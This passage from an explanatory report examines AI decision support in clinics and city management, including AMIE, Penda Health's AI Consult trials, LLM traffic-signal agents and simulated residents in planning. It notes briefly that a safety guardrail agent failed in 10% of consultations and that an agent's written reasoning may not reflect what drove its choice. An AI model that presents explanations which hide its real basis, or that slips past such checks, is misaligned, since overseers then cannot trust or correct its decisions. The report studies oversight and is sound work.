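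The guardrail failed in 10% of consultations, even though a separate agent checked every message. The doctors' review was also a safeguard, but their edits reduced the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 13 of the 60 scenarios and improved it in four. Some edits shortened the notes by removing the reasons for a diagnosis, which may have lowered the independent raters' scores. Those raters judged the reviewing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. When they didn't, the most common reason was that the doctor hadn't edited the notes properly.

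Letting a doctor edit the agent's note doesn't guarantee a better result. In this arrangement, the doctor hasn't met the patient and has to find the mistakes in a fluent draft that is usually right. The doctor can check the note against a transcript, but saves time only if this takes less time than a full consultation.

### From advice on request to background checks

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of AI Consult, Penda Health's clinical decision support tool. Penda runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

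The 2024 version advised clinicians when they clicked a button. Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases and rated 85 of the responses as good or outstanding, 14 as neutral and none as harmful; one case had too little information to judge. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often didn't act on correct advice. A more basic weakness is that clinicians have to ask for the advice, and the doctor in the anaemia case has no reason to ask because she is satisfied with her explanation.

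The January 2025 version checks the record automatically. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green mark means the model found no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can keep the original decision.

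Penda had to adjust when these alerts appeared and how often. An early design checked the record just before the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Another early design raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It also chose a fast model over stronger reasoning models because late advice was of little use.

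Penda randomly gave the new version to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
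| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These results come from real care, but raters judged that care from clinicians' notes, without meeting the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. Penda also coached the clinicians who had the tool, so the reductions reflect both the coaching and the software. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees took part in the analysis.

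When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a later trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The trial randomised clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and included 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts determined whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

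Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to the medical news site ReachMD. The medical site epocrates reports that this difference was not significant and that hospital admissions and deaths were similar in both groups. Reviewers who didn't know which group a clinician belonged to found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans with the tool. Antibiotic-related spending was also lower.

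Better decisions may have had little effect on the main outcome because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool. Suppose AI Consult reduced failures by 13%, the same proportion as treatment errors in the earlier study. The rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. With roughly 4,850 patients in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.021 × 0.979 / 4,850) = 0.6 percentage points

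and somewhat more after allowing for the fact that each clinician treated many patients. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of this size, but its result makes a large short-term benefit unlikely. Fourteen days is also too short to show the value of finding a slow bleed or a tumour.

Michigan Public (2026) reports one case where the benefit might take longer to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart, and she credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. This is one example of how the tool can help, and it doesn't establish how often that happens. The detection also depended on Njeri's examination, since AI Consult reads the record and can't listen to a heart.

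### Do clinicians keep their own judgement?

Clinicians can follow bad advice or fail to act on good advice, and Penda had to deal with the second problem first. Its tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, logging the alerts it would have raised. Penda's reviewers found that most of the alerts were sound, but in the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left only slightly fewer of these problems unresolved than those who couldn't. The company then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how their share of visits with unresolved red alerts compared with other people's. After these changes, that share fell substantially.

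The same measure could encourage automation bias. Rightly rejecting an alert counts the same as ignoring it, so clinicians can improve their ranking by complying with every alert. In the later trial, according to epocrates, experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians may have needed to question the rest.

Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but such reports can miss harm that nobody connects with the advice. Researchers also can't ethically plant dangerous advice in a study of real patients to see who follows it. Simulated cases with known errors would be a better test, as they were for Anthropic's study of permission prompts. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which unexplained AI recommendations led clinicians to "false confirmation", meaning they endorsed flawed reasoning because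 the AI appeared to agree with it.

Long use of such a tool could also weaken or improve a clinician's own skills. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used AI Consult. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an interruption. They still had the tool, so the fall doesn't show how they would work without it. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a few weeks while its program continued to log them. If those clinicians then triggered more alerts than colleagues who had never used the tool, that would suggest they had lost skills.

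In both arrangements that put a clinician in charge, the clinician remains responsible for the decision. ReachMD reports that clinicians in the Kenyan trial kept full responsibility and that patients never saw the tool. In Google's design, the reviewing doctor is accountable for the diagnosis and the plan. Vedadi and colleagues explain that regulations around the world reserve such decisions for licensed professionals, who must remain accountable for them. These rules determine who must make the decision, but not how a court would divide liability among the clinician, the clinic and the software company if wrong advice harmed a patient.

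## Decision support for cities

A change to a city's traffic lights or land use affects thousands of people who may want different things, whereas a doctor usually decides about one patient. The relevant information is often spread across several agencies. To plan a road closure for repairs, for example, a city may need pipe locations from the water department, traffic counts from the transport department, and the routes ambulance crews use from the ambulance service. Decisions also affect districts whose officials had no part in them, because roads, pipes and power lines cross district boundaries.

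Running a city hour by hour places different demands on an agent than planning it does. A traffic signal changes every half minute or so, too often for a person to approve each change, but engineers can measure the effect within the hour and reverse it. A planning department can spend months deciding where to put a school, but may wait years to learn whether it chose well. Researchers test agents for both kinds of work mostly in simulations.

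### Which architectures are common

*Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) surveys LLM systems for cities. Its tables for planning, transport, environment and public safety label 27 entries "single-agent" and 14 "multi-agent". Planning has four of each, while nine of the ten environmental entries are single-agent. The counts are only a rough guide, because some entries are benchmarks or forecasting models that don't choose actions.

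The tables have no label for human involvement. TrafficGPT analyses traffic data and leaves the final decision to human operators, but the tables list it only as a single-agent system. Han and colleagues discuss human-agent collaboration in the text, but one of their examples is a planning system whose "residents" are all language models.

### Traffic signals

In LLMLight, which Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLight*, introduced, one agent controls each junction. The program counts the waiting and approaching vehicles in every incoming lane and writes the counts as text. The prompt tells the model to give priority to long queues and less weight to distant vehicles. The model writes out its reasoning, then chooses which traffic gets a green light:

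- through traffic from east and west
- left turns from east and west
- through traffic from north and south
- left turns from north and south.

The green light lasts 30 seconds, followed by five seconds of yellow and red. The model can't change these times or combine the options. A bad choice can therefore cause delays, but it can't give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

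An LLMLight agent receives data only on traffic at its own junction. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan, Lai and Liu, 2025) also gives each agent data on neighbouring lanes that are more than half full, and on recent traffic and signals. If no neighbouring lane is congested, the agent chooses a signal immediately. If one lane is congested, the agent analyses the situation first, and if several are, it also predicts the traffic that each signal would produce. The agents coordinate by reading shared data rather than negotiating, because rounds of messages would take too long.

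Yuan and colleagues compared both systems with conventional control in a traffic simulator. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one set of traffic data per city.

| Control method | Jinan (12 junctions) | Hangzhou (16 junctions) | New York (196 junctions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 482 | 616 | 1,536 |
| MaxPressure, a rule that balances queues entering and leaving a junction | 283 | 325 | 1,223 |
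| Advanced-CoLight, trained by trial and error | 414 | 428 | 1,038 |
| LLMLight | 275 | 312 | 1,187 |
| CoLLMLight | 276 | 304 | 921 |

The measured benefit of using an LLM to control traffic signals depends heavily on the baseline. *Chat2SPaT* (2025), which presents an LLM tool for managing signal plans, reports that traffic agencies still use fixed timetables more than any other method, mainly because of cost and reliability. LLMLight cut travel time in Jinan by 43% compared with a fixed timetable, but MaxPressure achieved about 96% of that reduction without a language model.

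Advanced-CoLight was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was trained on an artificial road network. When Lai and colleagues trained it on the cities' own traffic, it roughly matched LLMLight in Jinan and beat it in Hangzhou. The LLM's advantage over this method is therefore mainly on unfamiliar roads.

Reading neighbours' traffic helped most in New York, where CoLLMLight's travel time was 22% shorter than LLMLight's. In Jinan it made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues measure how closely a junction is tied to its neighbours by adding up, for each neighbour,

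n × v / d

where n is the number of vehicles passing between the two in 30 seconds, v their average speed and d the length of the road. The average junction scores slightly lower in New York than in Jinan, but the highest score is 2.5 in New York and 0.7 in Jinan. Coordination therefore seems to matter most at a minority of busy, closely spaced junctions.

Most of CoLLMLight's improvement came from training its model on simulated traffic. An untrained version with the same information about its neighbours took 1,154 seconds in New York.

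All of these scores measure delays to vehicles, so a method that made pedestrians wait longer would score no worse. Lai and colleagues announced a partnership to put LLMLight on real roads. In their human evaluation, four traffic police officers, nine drivers and two AI specialists approved of its decisions in five scenarios.

### When one district exports its congestion

Suppose one road carries traffic from a western district to an eastern one. The road can hold 120 vehicles and has 40 on it. Each minute, 25 vehicles reach the last western junction, 20 of them enter the road, and 20 leave the road at its eastern end. The queue at that junction therefore grows by five vehicles a minute.

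The western agent, which reads only its own queues, gives eastbound traffic more green time and lets 28 vehicles through each minute. Its queue now shrinks by three a minute, but the number on the road grows by eight:

−3 + 8 = +5

The total still grows by five a minute, so the agent has only moved the congestion. After ten minutes the road is full. Vehicles back up into the western junction and block cross traffic, which leaves the western district worse off than before. If the eastern agent gives the crowded road more green time, it may push the vehicles into a third district. This failure doesn't require any messages between agents, unlike the spread of false claims in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

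| Who could detect it | Information available | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Western agent | Its own queues | 10 minutes, when vehicles can no longer leave |
| Agent that also reads neighbouring lanes over half full | The road between the districts | 2.5 minutes |
| Orchestrator with reports every five minutes | Both districts and the road | 5 minutes, when the western queue is down by 15 but the road has 40 more vehicles |
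| Shared simulator that looks 15 minutes ahead | A forecast for both districts | Before the change |
| Human operator with an alarm at 80% full | A map and cameras | 7 minutes |

An orchestrator needs the right reports to detect the problem. If each district sends only its own average waiting time, the western agent seems to be doing well and the eastern one badly. If neither district's report covers the road between them, the figures omit 40 extra vehicles.

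A simulator has to forecast far enough ahead. CoLLMLight's training scored signals by the queues over the next five steps, or just under three minutes. A forecast that short would show the road only slightly more than half full. The simulator also can't predict an event missing from its data, such as a burst water main.

An operator may know about the water main but can't review every signal decision. A network the size of the 196-junction New York one requires about 20,000 decisions an hour if each junction's signal is set every 35 seconds. The operator can instead set a limit in advance, such as no extra green time for a road that is 80% full. That would keep the queue in the western district. Deciding which district bears the delay means choosing between two groups of residents, and a lower average travel time doesn't show whether that choice is fair.

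### Systems that advise an operator

*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) argues that LLMs shouldn't control signals directly, because their answers can be slow and inconsistent. In its design, a smaller neural network forecasts queues and waiting times, the LLM reasons about the forecast, and a filter removes unsafe actions. The LLM's explanation is meant to help operators understand why a signal plan changed, but like any agent's written reasoning, it may not reflect what led to the choice.

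Han and colleagues describe a system by Otal and colleagues that uses models such as Llama 2 to support emergency dispatchers. The system can classify an emergency from a call or a social media post, recommend a response and alert other agencies when the call centre is overwhelmed. Human officials oversee its communication with dispatchers and the public.

If a caller reports water in a basement and a relative who can't climb the stairs, the model might classify the call as flooding and recommend a pump crew. A dispatcher who has heard the call can recognise that it needs a rescue team, because the dispatcher has evidence beyond the model's summary. During a major flood, when the city most needs the system, the dispatcher may have time to read only the summaries and so be less able to catch such errors.

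### A planner and a thousand simulated residents

For longer-term decisions, researchers have built agents that play planners and members of the public. Zhou and Jin (2024) tested this approach in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* on Huilongguan and Dahongmen, two areas of Beijing. Each had 42 sites to fill with schools, clinics, parks and other uses.

1. A planner agent reads a map and planning guidelines, then proposes a use for each site.
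2. The program creates 1,000 resident agents from census data, including parents, people who live alone and families with a sick member. Each agent receives information only about sites within 500 metres of its home.
3. Residents discuss the plan in four communities. In each of three rounds, 50 speak and the others receive a summary.
4. The planner revises each community's plan after its discussion.

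The residents can object, but the planner makes the final decision. Zhou and Jin scored the plans on four measures, each from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Huilongguan.

| Measure | Simulated discussion | Human planners | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic services within 500 m of home | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.773 |
| Residents within 300 m of a park or open space | 0.713 | 0.468 | 0.747 |
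| Residents' stated needs within 500 m | 0.787 | 0.650 | 0.708 |
| The same for marginalised groups | 0.773 | 0.475 | 0.716 |

The reinforcement-learning system was trained specifically to improve the first two measures and scored highest on both. The simulated discussion scored highest on the other two, but these use lists of needs that the resident agents wrote. If an agent asks for a clinic, a school, a park and an office area, and three of them are nearby, its score is 0.75. The human planners had no access to these agents. Their lower scores show that their plans matched the agents' wishes less well, which is weak evidence that real residents would like those plans less.

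When the agents stated their opinions without discussing them, the two need-based scores fell by only 4.1% to 6.3%, so much of the lead over the other methods came from asking the agents what they wanted. Zhou and Jin report that a few residents with special needs proposed changes that others came to support. They interpret this as minority views getting a fair hearing, but LLM agents also tend to agree with one another for poor reasons. The study left out land ownership and development costs, which often determine whether a real plan is possible.

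*LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces a single discussion with a cycle. Resident agents simulate daily life under the proposed plan and comment on the places they visit and the journeys between them. A planner agent looks for recurring complaints, tests changes on the map and reverses those that make the plan worse. The residents then live under the revised plan.

Ni and colleagues score plans by the distance the agents travel and by an LLM's rating of each agent's satisfaction. They report better results than earlier methods. The cycle can reveal a practical problem, such as a long trip to a clinic, that a list of preferences might miss. But simulated people still generate both the complaints and the satisfaction scores.

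### Do simulated residents answer like real ones?

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared eight language models with 843 people in a US survey about affordable housing. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 4 for a development two miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The main measure was

(change in owners' support) − (change in renters' support)

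averaged over Democrats, Republicans and Independents. It was −0.285 for the real respondents, meaning that owners' support fell more than renters' when the housing moved closer. One model, Qwen 2.5 14B, came close with −0.242. It was the only one to meet the researchers' standard for a match, and some of the others showed no effect or the opposite one.

The match hid large errors. Qwen understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents. Within a typical group, its answers had about a tenth of the variance of real people's. Reversing the order of the questions shifted its estimate by 0.367, more than the effect being estimated. In three models, between 21% and 35% of the answers changed when the model was asked to give an explanation first.

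For a planner, the missing variance may be the most serious problem, because it makes a divided neighbourhood look united. Adding more agents doesn't solve this if they all run on the same model. The models in this test had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, but a developer would have to show that with a similar test on the groups the plan affects.

Earlier evidence is also mixed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work in which LLMs reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys, and later studies in which they misrepresented differences within the population. The best argument for simulated residents is that conventional consultation has gaps too. Cai and colleagues point out that records of public meetings cover only the people who attend, and that surveys need a new sample for each site.

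Simulations can still help a city prepare for consultation. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) suggests that a city can use a simulated audience to anticipate questions on topics such as cost and timing. In the paper's experiment, real people consulted LLM agents about a project in a fictional city. This approach collects people's actual views, although the participants were paid online workers with no stake in the outcome.

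### What cities have put into use

Reports of working systems come mostly from vendors and officials. Airport Technology's *From insight to action* covers a 2026 Huawei conference, where a company vice-president described an agent in Shenzhen called Long Xiao Er. Before Typhoon Noul, it analysed over 740,000 images, identified more than 900 abnormal incidents and helped send over 2,800 warnings to front-line staff. At five seconds per image, one person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to examine them. But these figures don't show how many hazards the agent missed or how many warnings were false. Staff could estimate both by checking a random sample of the images it didn't flag and following up a sample of the warnings.

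Attendees also heard that Guangzhou has 20 government agents in operation, including an office assistant that serves 26,000 public employees. The city aims to have 50 by the end of the year. Huawei sells the infrastructure for such systems, and Airport Technology reports no independent evaluation of these claims.

In the United States, WSFL-TV's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns* reports that Tucson uses AI to identify water pipes that are likely to fail, and Dearborn uses a translation bot for residents. Washington has tested a tool for searching public data. The descriptions don't show that any of these tools chooses its own actions over several steps. Chu (2026) stresses in *Between Hype and Reality* that progress in local government depends on the workers and operations behind the technology.

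### Accountability to residents

A policy can improve a city's average outcome while leaving some residents worse off. Lai and colleagues tested traffic-signal control systems trained on Jinan's road network on New York's larger one. The best conventional learning methods had waiting times 50% to 58% longer than LLMLight's, though their travel times were closer. Lai and colleagues suggest that these methods may have kept short queues waiting to clear long ones, which they describe as a question of fairness between drivers.

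Han and colleagues warn that poorer sensor coverage and lower participation in underserved areas can reinforce existing inequalities. If a district has few traffic sensors, for example, an agent may treat missing data as a lack of congestion and give the district's roads less green-light time.

Some cities publish information that residents can use to question such decisions. WSFL-TV reports that Lebanon, New Hampshire, lists every AI tool it uses, and San Jose reviews each year how its algorithms affect residents. The National League of Cities recommends privacy rules for AI and labels on AI-generated public content, and suggests public listening sessions where people are anxious about a technology. At the Huawei conference, the vice-president described a fully autonomous procedure for detecting and dealing with unlicensed street traders in Shenzhen. Besides these measures, a trader whom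 such a system wrongly identifies needs an official who can examine the evidence and reverse the decision.
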